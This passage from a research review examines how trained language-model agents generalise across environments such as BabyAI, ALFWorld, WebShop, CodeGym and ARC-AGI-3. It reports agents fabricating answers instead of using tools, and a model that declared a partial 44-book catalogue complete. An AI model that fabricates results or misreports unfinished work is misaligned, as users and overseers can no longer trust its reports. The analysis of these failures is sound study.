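This mechanism is plausible, since copying an action from a list is easier than working out its exact wording. However, the same agent gained 5.62 points on TextCraft and 1.57 on ALFWorld, so any dependence on the list did not harm it in every environment. The comparison between environments also cannot isolate the effect of the list, because BabyAI differs from WebShop in its goals, vocabulary and task length too.

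#### A direct test of the action list

A student project at Stanford University varied only the list of valid actions. The students trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct twice on BabyAI with GRPO, using the same tasks and settings. One version received the list at every step, while the other had only a few fixed example commands in its instructions. If the list causes poor transfer, the second version should do better in a new environment.

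The students tested both versions on ALFWorld. They also tested both on BabyAI without the list, to see whether the version trained with the list had come to rely on it. BabyAI scores are higher when the agent finishes in fewer steps.

| Training on BabyAI | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| With the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
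| Without the list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

The two trained versions did equally well on BabyAI, and neither improved on ALFWorld. Withholding the list lowered the untrained model's score by 0.085, but it lowered the score of the version trained with the list by only 0.048, so training had apparently made the model less dependent on the list.

In a third test, the students added a list of valid actions to every reply from ALFWorld. This should have helped if the trained agents failed only because the familiar list was missing, but their score stayed at 0.013.

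The students conclude that the training tasks caused the poor transfer, and that changing the interface is unlikely to improve it. BabyAI rewards an agent for reacting to whatever is in view, while ALFWorld requires it to search several places, keep track of an object's state and do things in the right order.

In one example, the trained agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It went straight to the fridge, which contained no apple, and picked up a potato instead of searching elsewhere. It later got stuck in a loop, trying to put the potato in the microwave and to cool it with "refrigerator 1", although ALFWorld's name for the object was "fridge 1".

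#### How much weight the test can bear

The students did not test WebShop, where the large loss had occurred. On ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' BabyAI agent had done slightly better than the base model, so the students had no loss to explain there. The list could still have caused the loss on WebShop.

Any harm from BabyAI training would also be hard to see in the ALFWorld scores, because the untrained model had almost no performance to lose. It scored 0.013, about one success in the 80 games tested, and the trained model scored the same. Because the untrained model failed just as often, we can't tell whether BabyAI training taught the agent its behaviour in the potato incident or left it in place.

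The scores may have been so low partly because, in the students' standard test, ALFWorld listed the valid actions only at the start of a game. Che and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 11.48% of ALFWorld tasks when each prompt listed the valid actions and 0.02% when it did not. Without the list, 98% of its steps produced no executed action. But the missing list cannot fully explain the smaller model's low scores, because adding it at every step did not help.

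The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.56 in Xi and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, a difference of 26 points between test setups without any training. This is much more than the average effect of training in another environment, so comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark is a poor way to judge transfer.

The students' agents also learned less than Xi and colleagues' larger agent, which they were meant to explain. Their BabyAI scores rose by about 0.05, or five points on the scale of the earlier tables, while the larger agent gained almost 22 points. They therefore had less opportunity to become dependent on anything. Each version came from a single training run, and the BabyAI test used only 50 tasks. BabyAI also has a command that requests the valid actions, so agents may still have been able to get the list when it was not provided automatically.

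The test with the list withheld is still evidence against a strong dependence on the list, at least in BabyAI and for this small model. The evidence that the training tasks limit transfer is weaker, because the students ruled out two explanations based on the interface but did not train an agent on a wider range of tasks to see whether transfer improved. Repeating the experiment with the larger model and with WebShop as the test would be more conclusive.

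#### Dependence on the interface in imitation-trained agents

Other results show that training can make an agent dependent on a particular interface. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments but left the tasks unchanged. One set of new names consisted of synonyms and another of meaningless symbols. The instructions described what each renamed action did.

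They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from a collection of environments that included ALFWorld, WebShop and BabyAI. The table gives its ALFWorld scores.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no agent training | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

Training raised the model's score by five points with the original names, but when the names changed, the trained model scored more than ten points below the untrained one. Gu and colleagues found that trained agents often continued to use the old names. In a separate version of WebShop, an SFT agent with about 14 billion parameters fell from 61.2 to 4.44 with synonyms and to 3.08 with symbols. GPT-5-mini lost only two points with synonyms but fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, so the symbols may have made the environment itself harder.

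These agents learned by imitation, and Lv and colleagues found that RL agents handle new names much better. The results do not show that BabyAI's list harmed the RL agent, but they are a reason not to rule out the interface as a cause of poor transfer after only one small test.

### How agents fail in unfamiliar environments

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort failed runs into eight types of error. Three of them are particularly informative:

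- **Confirmation bias.** The agent becomes confident that it has the answer or has finished an important step, and does not check. This accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting, including those where the agent had trained.
- **Guessing or fabrication.** The agent relies on memory or an unsupported guess when it should use its tools. In SearchQA, this made up 23.8% of failures by agents trained there and 21.2% by agents trained elsewhere.
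- **Inconsistent memory.** The agent forgets what it has already done or found, and may repeat completed steps. In WebShop, the share rose from 4.3% for agents trained there to 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

Only the last of these became much more common when the environment was new. WebShop returns long pages of product details, and Xi and colleagues suggest that agents trained elsewhere struggle to extract the relevant information and act on it coherently. In their sample runs, the base model has the same problem.

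Fabrication seems to have a different cause. Its share in SearchQA was about the same whether or not the agent had trained there, so unfamiliarity with the environment does not explain it well. An outcome reward that scores a guess no lower than an admission of failure could lead agents to fabricate in any environment, as it may have done for the search agents that never abstained.

The percentages are shares of failures, and agents fail more often in new environments. In WebShop, 7-billion-parameter agents trained in other environments scored 32 on average, compared with 86.5 for the agent trained in WebShop. Failures from inconsistent memory therefore increased by a larger factor than their share, which rose from 4.3% to 21.9%.

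The labels are uncertain because a language model assigned them, and some of the categories overlap. For example, an agent that stops early because it wrongly believes it has finished could be labelled as showing confirmation bias or as failing to end the task correctly. The large difference in WebShop is more credible than small differences between neighbouring categories.

### Training in several environments

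Xi and colleagues tested whether an agent generalises better after training in two environments than after training in one. They took the agent trained in each of the five environments and continued its training in each of the other four, which gave 20 ordered pairs.

#### What agents kept and what they learned

The agents forgot little. Training in a second environment lowered the score in the first by an average of two points over the 20 pairs. For example, the WebShop agent's score in WebShop went from 86.50 to 86.32 after training in TextCraft. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where an agent's score fell from 80.88 to 71.63 after training on SearchQA.

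Agents also learned the second environment well in most cases. On average they scored 2.3 points lower than an agent trained only in that environment, and they scored higher in five of the 20 pairs. In the worst case, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59 on BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for an agent trained only there. Xi and colleagues say that the agents matched or exceeded the scores of agents trained only in the second environment, which is slightly more favourable than their full results.

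#### Whether a second environment improves generalisation

Each of these agents was still untrained in three environments. Its average gain over the base model in those three can be compared with the gain after training in a single environment.

| Number of training environments | Average gain in unseen environments |
|---|---|
| One | 3.4 points |
| Two, in sequence | 3.8 points |

Training in a second environment barely changed the average score, but it changed some individual scores substantially. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.04, compared with 47.07 after training in SearchQA alone. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from the base model's 67.00 to 49.65, although training in either environment alone had raised it.

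Training on BabyAI again lowered WebShop scores, from 38.30 to 23.00 for the TextCraft agent and from 34.31 to 25.68 for the ALFWorld agent. The SearchQA agent's score fell much less, from 47.07 to 44.36. Its prior search training may have limited the drop, but one pair of environments is too little evidence to establish that.

#### How the order matters

The order of training strongly affected performance in unseen environments, with SearchQA and BabyAI the clearest example. The last column is the average of the other three.

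| Training | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 29.6 |
| SearchQA only | 47.07 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 33.0 |
| BabyAI only | 10.25 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 25.9 |
| BabyAI, then SearchQA | 33.71 | 40.63 | 24.06 | 32.8 |
| SearchQA, then BabyAI | 44.36 | 25.00 | 14.06 | 27.8 |

Training in BabyAI first was better by 15.63 points on TextCraft and 10.00 on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this to an easy-to-hard curriculum, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little. An agent might learn basic habits in the easier environment and then build on them.

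On WebShop, however, the same order did 10.65 points worse, which we would not expect if starting with easier tasks helped in general. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA also did no better on average than training on SearchQA alone. The results show that order matters, but this pair offers limited support for the proposed reason.

#### Training in all five

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks from all of them. The agents trained sequentially ended with scores similar to the agent trained on the mixture, and the order of the environments had little effect on the final result. During the long sequences, agents were most prone to forgetting ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere had helped least. The study tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

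The order probably mattered less here because the agent trained in all five environments, whereas the earlier differences appeared in environments the agent had never trained in. These runs therefore show that one model can hold several sets of skills at once, but they cannot show whether it would do better in a sixth environment.

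## Training methods meant to prepare agents for unknown conditions

Developers rarely know every tool and environment an agent will encounter in use. They can prepare it by training in environments that teach widely useful skills, or by disturbing a familiar environment during training. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, adding a second training environment barely improved agents' performance in new environments, but choosing the training environments better, or using thousands of them, might help more.

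### Which environment to train in

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, examines which properties of a training environment best preserve an agent's performance in other environments. The researchers used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, in one of four environments at a time (WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and ScienceWorld) and tested it in the others.

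They focused on two properties. State information richness is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step, measured as the average number of characters in the text that describes the current state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. They estimated it from the average length of a run, with a limit of 50 steps, and counted every failed run as 50. If a share $p$ of runs succeed and these take $L$ steps on average, the estimate is

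$$C = pL + 50(1-p).$$

The estimate therefore depends on the model as well as the environment. If a model solves 14% of a set of puzzles in eight steps each and fails the rest, then $C = 0.14\times 8 + 0.86\times 50 \approx 44$, which is also the value for Sokoban. A short task that the model usually fails can appear to require long plans.

The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so the researchers could not have detected a drop in performance there. They therefore prepared two stronger starting models. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop, and the other also had SFT on expert runs from ScienceWorld mixed with the model's own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop.

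The table gives success rates for the starting model with SFT, averaged over three training runs. Bold marks the training environment. The bold scores and the last column are calculated from the study's figures.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Planning complexity | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | – |
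| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% | −3.7 points |
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** | −2.2 points |

Every agent got worse in all three environments where it had not been trained with RL, whereas Xi and colleagues found a small average gain. One likely reason is that this starting model had already been trained on three of the four environments, all except Sokoban, so its scores largely measure how much it forgot.

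Tencent's Yuanbao team reports in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) that RL on search tasks alone improved a model's searching but lowered its scores on most tests of general ability, particularly mathematics, science and logic. The team added a second stage that combines search training with learning from four expert models, and claims that this restores the lost abilities.

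The Meta researchers conclude that training environments with rich information and complex planning help an agent keep its abilities in other environments. ScienceWorld and Sokoban have both properties, while WebShop requires less planning and ALFWorld provides less information. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles harmed performance in other environments less than training on ALFWorld's household chores did.

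However, with only four environments, many other properties could produce the same order. One is how much each agent learned in training. The ALFWorld agent gained 60.6 points in its own environment, while the ScienceWorld agent gained only 20.2. To check this, the researchers doubled the Sokoban training. The gain there rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points, and they report that Sokoban kept its advantage.

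The Sokoban agent's advantage did shrink. Its average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, about the same as the WebShop agent's. Its score in ScienceWorld fell from 13.0% to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%. The amount of training therefore matters too, though the researchers call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

### Adding irrelevant details to observations

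The researchers tested one of the properties directly by making observations richer without changing the task, the available actions or the rewards. In about half the training runs, they added short pieces of irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue. They advise adding more text only until the agent's score in its training environment drops noticeably, because too much makes the task hard to learn.

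They tried this in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban with both starting models, which gives 15 scores in environments the agents hadn't trained in. The added text raised 11 of them, lowered three and left one unchanged. The average drop from the starting model's score shrank from 6.8 to 4.0 points. The largest improvement was in WebShop, where an agent trained in Sokoban scored 24.8%, up from 15.0% without the added text. But 14 of the 15 scores were still below the starting model's, so the method mostly reduced the losses from training.

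The researchers treat these results as causal evidence that richness matters. However, the added text made the observations vary as well as lengthening them, and that variation could discourage the agent from relying on exact wording. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would show how much of the benefit comes from length alone.

The choice of text can also compromise the test. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* suggests, for example, adding a monitor to an ALFWorld room and having it show a random WebShop page. An agent trained this way would have seen WebShop text before being tested on WebShop.

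### Prior SFT and step-by-step reasoning

Comparing the two starting models also shows how earlier SFT affects what an agent forgets during RL. The table gives success rates before and after RL in another environment.

| RL environment | Test environment | In the SFT data? | Start without SFT | Start with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | yes | 34.4% → 15.2% | 38.3% → 30.5% |
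| WebShop | ALFWorld | yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | no | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | no | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

SFT protected performance in the environments it covered. The ALFWorld and WebShop recordings were the model's own runs with the failures left in, so even imperfect examples seem to have helped. In Sokoban, which the SFT data did not cover, the model with SFT lost four to five points, while the model without it lost none. The researchers recommend making the SFT data as broad as possible when the later use is unknown, but the evidence for harm comes from only one environment.

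They also trained and tested agents without step-by-step reasoning, so that each agent gave only its next action. This sometimes improved performance in the training environment. For example, when training began without prior SFT, the ALFWorld agent scored 77% in ALFWorld without reasoning, compared with 73% with it. But scores in other environments fell in 13 of 17 comparisons. In the most extreme case, an ALFWorld agent scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

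The researchers suggest that an agent trained without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. However, they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, and the starting model might also do worse without it. Testing the starting model with and without reasoning would show how much of the drop in performance comes from training.

### Thousands of environments from coding problems

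A developer can also generate many environments instead of choosing one. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, developed at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University. The results are the developers' own claims.

CodeGym starts from a programming problem with a known solution. A language model splits the solution into small functions and turns them into tools. The agent receives the problem and the tools' documentation but not all of the data, so it has to call the tools to find the answer.

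In one example, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list of five numbers. One tool gives the target and the length of the list, another gives the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer. The agent looks up the first three positions and finds 2, 5 and 9. Because the list is sorted, the remaining numbers cannot be closer, so it submits 9 and earns the outcome reward.

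The automatic conversion can produce environments that crash or have no solution. To filter these out, Du and colleagues have a language model write ten programs that try to solve each environment with its tools. The environment passes if at least one program gives the right output on every test case. They then keep tasks that take 10 to 256 tool calls and offer at least four tools, and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fails in at least three of four attempts. This leaves about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks, which take 44 steps on average.

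Five models were trained with GRPO and tested on tasks unrelated to CodeGym. τ-Bench tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user, call tools and follow the rules of an airline or a shop. The last column covers six tests, including two that test reasoning without tools.

| Base model | τ-Bench, airline | τ-Bench, retail | ALFWorld | Average gain, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.8 → 17.3 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 43.6 → 51.3 | 2.8 |
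| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.6 → 21.3 | 32.0 → 39.2 | 59.2 → 72.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.8 → 31.2 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 25.2 → 31.2 | 49.2 → 57.0 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 4.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 → 43.2 | 37.7 → 43.0 | 62.4 → 64.4 | 2.4 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained an average of 8.7 points across the airline and retail tasks of τ-Bench. Every model improved on both parts of τ-Bench and on ALFWorld. These results are more encouraging than those from single environments, and the tests come from other developers. But the three largest models were each trained only once, and the ALFWorld test used only 50 tasks.

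The results do not establish that the variety of environments caused the gains, because CodeGym also provides long tasks, reliable rewards and a suitable level of difficulty. A better test of variety would keep the number of tasks fixed and draw them from 100 environments in one case and 13,000 in the other.

Du and colleagues also compared RL with SFT for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each SFT version trained on 10,000 recorded runs from CodeGym.

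| Training | Unseen CodeGym environments | Average of six outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| SFT on runs of the solution programs | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| SFT on a stronger model's successful runs | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| RL | 81.0 | 49.6 |

SFT on the solution programs lowered the average outside CodeGym by one point, but SFT on a stronger model's runs raised it by 5.6 points, about three quarters of the gain from RL. These results support a weaker claim than the CodeGym paper's conclusion that SFT causes a marked loss outside CodeGym. The stronger model's runs may be more useful examples because it had to work with the tools' replies, whereas the solution programs go straight to the answer. Imitating the stronger model may also have passed on abilities that have little to do with CodeGym.

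Not every model trained in varied environments learned to recover from errors. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model made the most tool calls, partly because it often repeated a call with the same parameters after an unsatisfactory response.

### From office tasks to software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with far fewer but more realistic tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, which built the training environment. The environment has 363 training tasks in 27 categories of professional work, such as editing spreadsheets, scheduling meetings and searching files. A successful run usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. None of the tasks is about software engineering, although some use a terminal.

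They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a large open model that rarely solved these tasks at first. It began with SFT on 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then had RL on the same tasks. A program scores each run by the share of the task's requirements it meets, $r_g$. Runs that meet less than half of them can also earn a minimum reward for effort, so that

$$r=\max(r_g, e), \qquad e \le 0.40.$$

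The value of $e$ rises with the number of tool calls, up to six, and is higher if the agent uses more than three different tools and ends the run normally. An agent that does all this but meets none of the requirements gets 0.40, as much as one that meets 40% of them.

The table gives the scores before and after the full training. The first row covers tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, and the other rows cover outside benchmarks.

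| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (function calls) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work in a terminal) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

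The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the strongest evidence of transfer, because the training included no tasks of that kind. If the two versions had different outcomes on 20% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gain. The larger gain on Toolathlon is weaker evidence, because the training environment reused some of that benchmark's tool servers and schemas.

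Mehta and colleagues also examined whether the agent worked differently after training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs that included a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112. Checking was also more careful in office tasks. When asked to catalogue a library, the original model produced a partial file of 44 books, read it back and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two versions of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

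These changes suggest that the agent learned habits useful in both kinds of work. But Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run and did not separate the effects of SFT and RL. The agent may have picked up Kimi K2.6's working habits from the recorded runs. The effort reward may also have trained the agent to keep trying and finish properly, although it did not directly reward testing.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) avoids the first of these complications by using RL alone. It trains Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks and compares the model before and after on six outside benchmarks. The training tasks and reward favoured every change in behaviour that the paper identifies. A developer who wants an agent to check its work therefore probably needs tasks in which checking affects the reward.

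A second training pass through the 363 office tasks did not improve performance, and a third made it worse. Mehta and colleagues suggest that new tasks would be more useful than further repetition.

### Rehearsing disturbances

Lv and colleagues instead changed the recordings used for SFT, to repair the failures their own sandbox had revealed. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), replaces some of the clean recordings with disturbed versions:

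$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}\;\cup\;\alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ is the set of clean recordings, $\mathcal{G}$ is the procedure that disturbs them, and $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that are disturbed. The default $\alpha=0.3$ gives seven clean recordings for every three disturbed ones.

PAFT uses three kinds of disturbance. Feedback disturbances insert an unexpected reply, such as a message that a tool is out of date, followed by a corrected call. Fatal-error disturbances insert an error the agent cannot get around, followed by a refusal. Naming disturbances reword the names and descriptions of tools. In each case, the model sees the problem and learns to imitate the right response.

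Lv and colleagues tested PAFT on four of the hardest changes in the sandbox. The first three columns give the percentage change in accuracy relative to unaltered tools, and the last gives the refusal rate. Each cell shows the result for ordinary SFT, then for PAFT.

| Training steps | Familiar name, old use forbidden | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order of lookups | Refusals after fatal errors |
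|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −67.7 / +28.6 | −48.2 / +26.5 | −39.9 / +22.7 | 0.3% / 99.3% |
| 400 | −53.9 / +5.6 | −45.4 / +4.9 | −32.5 / −2.8 | 0.0% / 97.8% |
| 600 | −51.3 / −2.5 | −46.4 / −2.9 | −33.0 / −10.7 | 0.1% / 99.6% |
| 800 | −50.4 / −4.1 | −45.3 / −5.3 | −28.0 / −9.8 | 0.2% / 99.6% |

PAFT changes only the training data, yet the improvement is large. At 800 steps, it removes most of the accuracy loss in all three tests, and the trained agent almost always refuses impossible tasks.

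#### How a change can be positive

The change of +28.6 is more likely to come from using the ordinary SFT agent at the same stage of training as the baseline than from the altered tools making the tasks easier. After 200 steps, that agent scored only 65.6% with unaltered tools. A 28.6% increase would bring that score to about 84%, so PAFT may just have taught the model to use the tools faster.

The ordinary SFT agent's baseline then rose to 80.8%, 81.6% and 82.3%. The changes in the first column, applied to these baselines, imply that the PAFT agent's accuracy with the forbidden tool was about 84%, 85%, 80% and 79% at the four stages. The fall from +28.6 to −4.1 would come mostly from the rising baseline, with only a small decline in the PAFT agent's accuracy.

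This calculation assumes that both agents share a baseline. If the baseline is instead the PAFT agent's own score with unaltered tools, the positive changes mean it did better when the tools were altered, which would be hard to explain. Reporting both agents' accuracy with and without each alteration would show which baseline was used.

#### Which disturbance repairs which failure

Lv and colleagues also trained agents with one kind of disturbance at a time, for 800 steps.

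| Disturbance in training | Familiar name, old use forbidden | Redirection to another tool | Reversed order of lookups | Refusals after fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Naming only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

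Training on each kind of disturbance mainly fixed the failure that resembled it. Training on redirections almost eliminated the loss from redirections, but the agent still refused only 1.7% of the time after a fatal error. Training on fatal errors produced the opposite pattern. An agent can therefore learn to respond to one type of error message without learning to respond to errors in general.

The share of disturbed recordings, $\alpha$, mattered less than their kind. With all three kinds, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.3 improved every result, but raising it to 0.4 made every result slightly worse. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many disturbed recordings leave too few clear examples of ordinary tasks.

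### Whether rehearsal counts as generalisation

An agent that handles disturbances it has practised is robust to them, but this does not show that it can handle new ones. PAFT's results on redirections and fatal errors show only robustness to practised disturbances. The training and test used different places and separately generated messages, but the agent had practised the same response to the same type of event. ToolEVO had a similar limitation, because its agents practised following hints like those in the test.

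The test that reverses the order of lookups is better evidence of generalisation, because none of the three disturbances changes the order in which an agent has to use its tools. Naming disturbances still reduced the loss from 28.0% to 10.6%. Lv and colleagues argue that rewording the tools makes the agent read their descriptions, which also contain the new order. The forbidden-tool test gives similar evidence, because the agent had practised with new names for old functions but not with an old name for a new function.

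Feedback disturbances also reduced the loss with the forbidden tool from 50.4% to 30.1%, although the link is less obvious here. Perhaps they taught the agent to pay more attention to text it would otherwise ignore. The results suggest that PAFT taught a general habit of reading tool descriptions, but not a general ability to recognise when a task is impossible. The four tests did not include requests with missing information, which would show whether the agent had learned to refuse for reasons other than a fatal error.

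### Varied environments compared with deliberate disturbance

PAFT requires far fewer resources because it edits recordings that the developer already has and then uses ordinary SFT. CodeGym uses a language model to build and check each environment, then runs RL with eight attempts at each of 512 tasks per training step, or about 410,000 runs over 100 steps. Mehta and colleagues needed fewer tasks, but people had to write them, and the training used 64 high-end processors. Adding irrelevant text requires almost no extra resources, although the agent still needs RL.

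Deliberate disturbance also requires more knowledge of what will go wrong, because the developer has to anticipate the disturbance and know the right response to it before writing a corrected recording. Automation can remove some of this work. In *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one language model looks for patterns in the agent's failed runs, and another generates new tasks that target them. For instance, if the agent often picks the wrong version of a product, the new tasks contain several similar products.

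This method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the retail part of τ²-Bench from 66.4 to 74.9 and did better than RL on general synthetic tasks. The generated tasks that Wang and colleagues show as examples also come from retail customer service, so the gain is not evidence of transfer to a new domain. The method can find weaknesses that the developer did not anticipate, but only if they cause failures in the training environment.

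The two strategies are also supported by different kinds of evidence. Training on CodeGym and on the office tasks improved performance on benchmarks from other developers, but it is unclear which feature of the training was responsible. PAFT's ablation makes the causes much clearer, but it covers only one small model in a sandbox with twelve tools.

Training in varied environments may still leave an agent unprepared for unreliable tools. CodeGym keeps only environments with a working solution, so its agents never train on an impossible task. Mehta and colleagues removed 27 of their 430 tasks because the tasks depended on rate-limited services or did not run consistently. Both decisions make the rewards more reliable but also remove the conditions under which Lv and colleagues' agents invented answers.

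PAFT covers some of those conditions but does not teach the agent anything about a new domain. A developer could combine the strategies by making some CodeGym tools fail and rewarding the agent for refusing when no other route exists. It would be useful first to run the CodeGym agents in Lv and colleagues' sandbox and the PAFT agent on τ-Bench, to see how well each method already handles the problem the other was designed for.

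## Frontier models in unfamiliar interactive games

Most of the agents that lost accuracy when their tools changed, or gained little outside their training environment, were small open models. Frontier models, the most capable ones from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are much larger and were probably trained on a wider range of tasks. So they may cope better with new conditions, as GPT-5-mini did with some kinds of bad search results.

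ARC-AGI-3 tests models on video games without instructions. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built the benchmark and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing changes between actions. A language model gets the grid as text, and its prompt says only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to play to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the game does not explain this to the player.

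The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that things fall. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, ARC Prize checked whether one program that solved two games could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

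There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games, called the semi-private set, to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and, by design, share few mechanics with the public ones.

### Scoring by efficiency

ARC Prize tested each candidate game on ten members of the public who had never seen it, and considered only those that at least two completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

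The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on level $l$, $a_l$, with a human baseline $h_l$. The baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level. Testers who gave up do not count, so on difficult levels the baseline comes from the more successful players. If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\cdot\min\big(1.15,\,(h_l/a_l)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

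*Schema* (2026), which tests another agent on the public games, gives this formula. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of ten actions. An agent completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 50 actions, then gets stuck. Those levels score 1, 0.25 and 0.04. Later levels carry more weight, so the game score is $(1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times0.04)/15$, or 10.8%. Being slow on an early level therefore lowers the score less than being equally slow on a later one. An agent that completed every level with twice the human number of actions would score 25%.

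Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, which worked fairly well in a 2025 preview competition. The winning entry used a small network, trained with RL, to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying many actions until a combination worked. ARC Prize now also stops a frontier model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as humans did.

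### Scores from March to September

The table shows official scores. Those for March come from the April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3*.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

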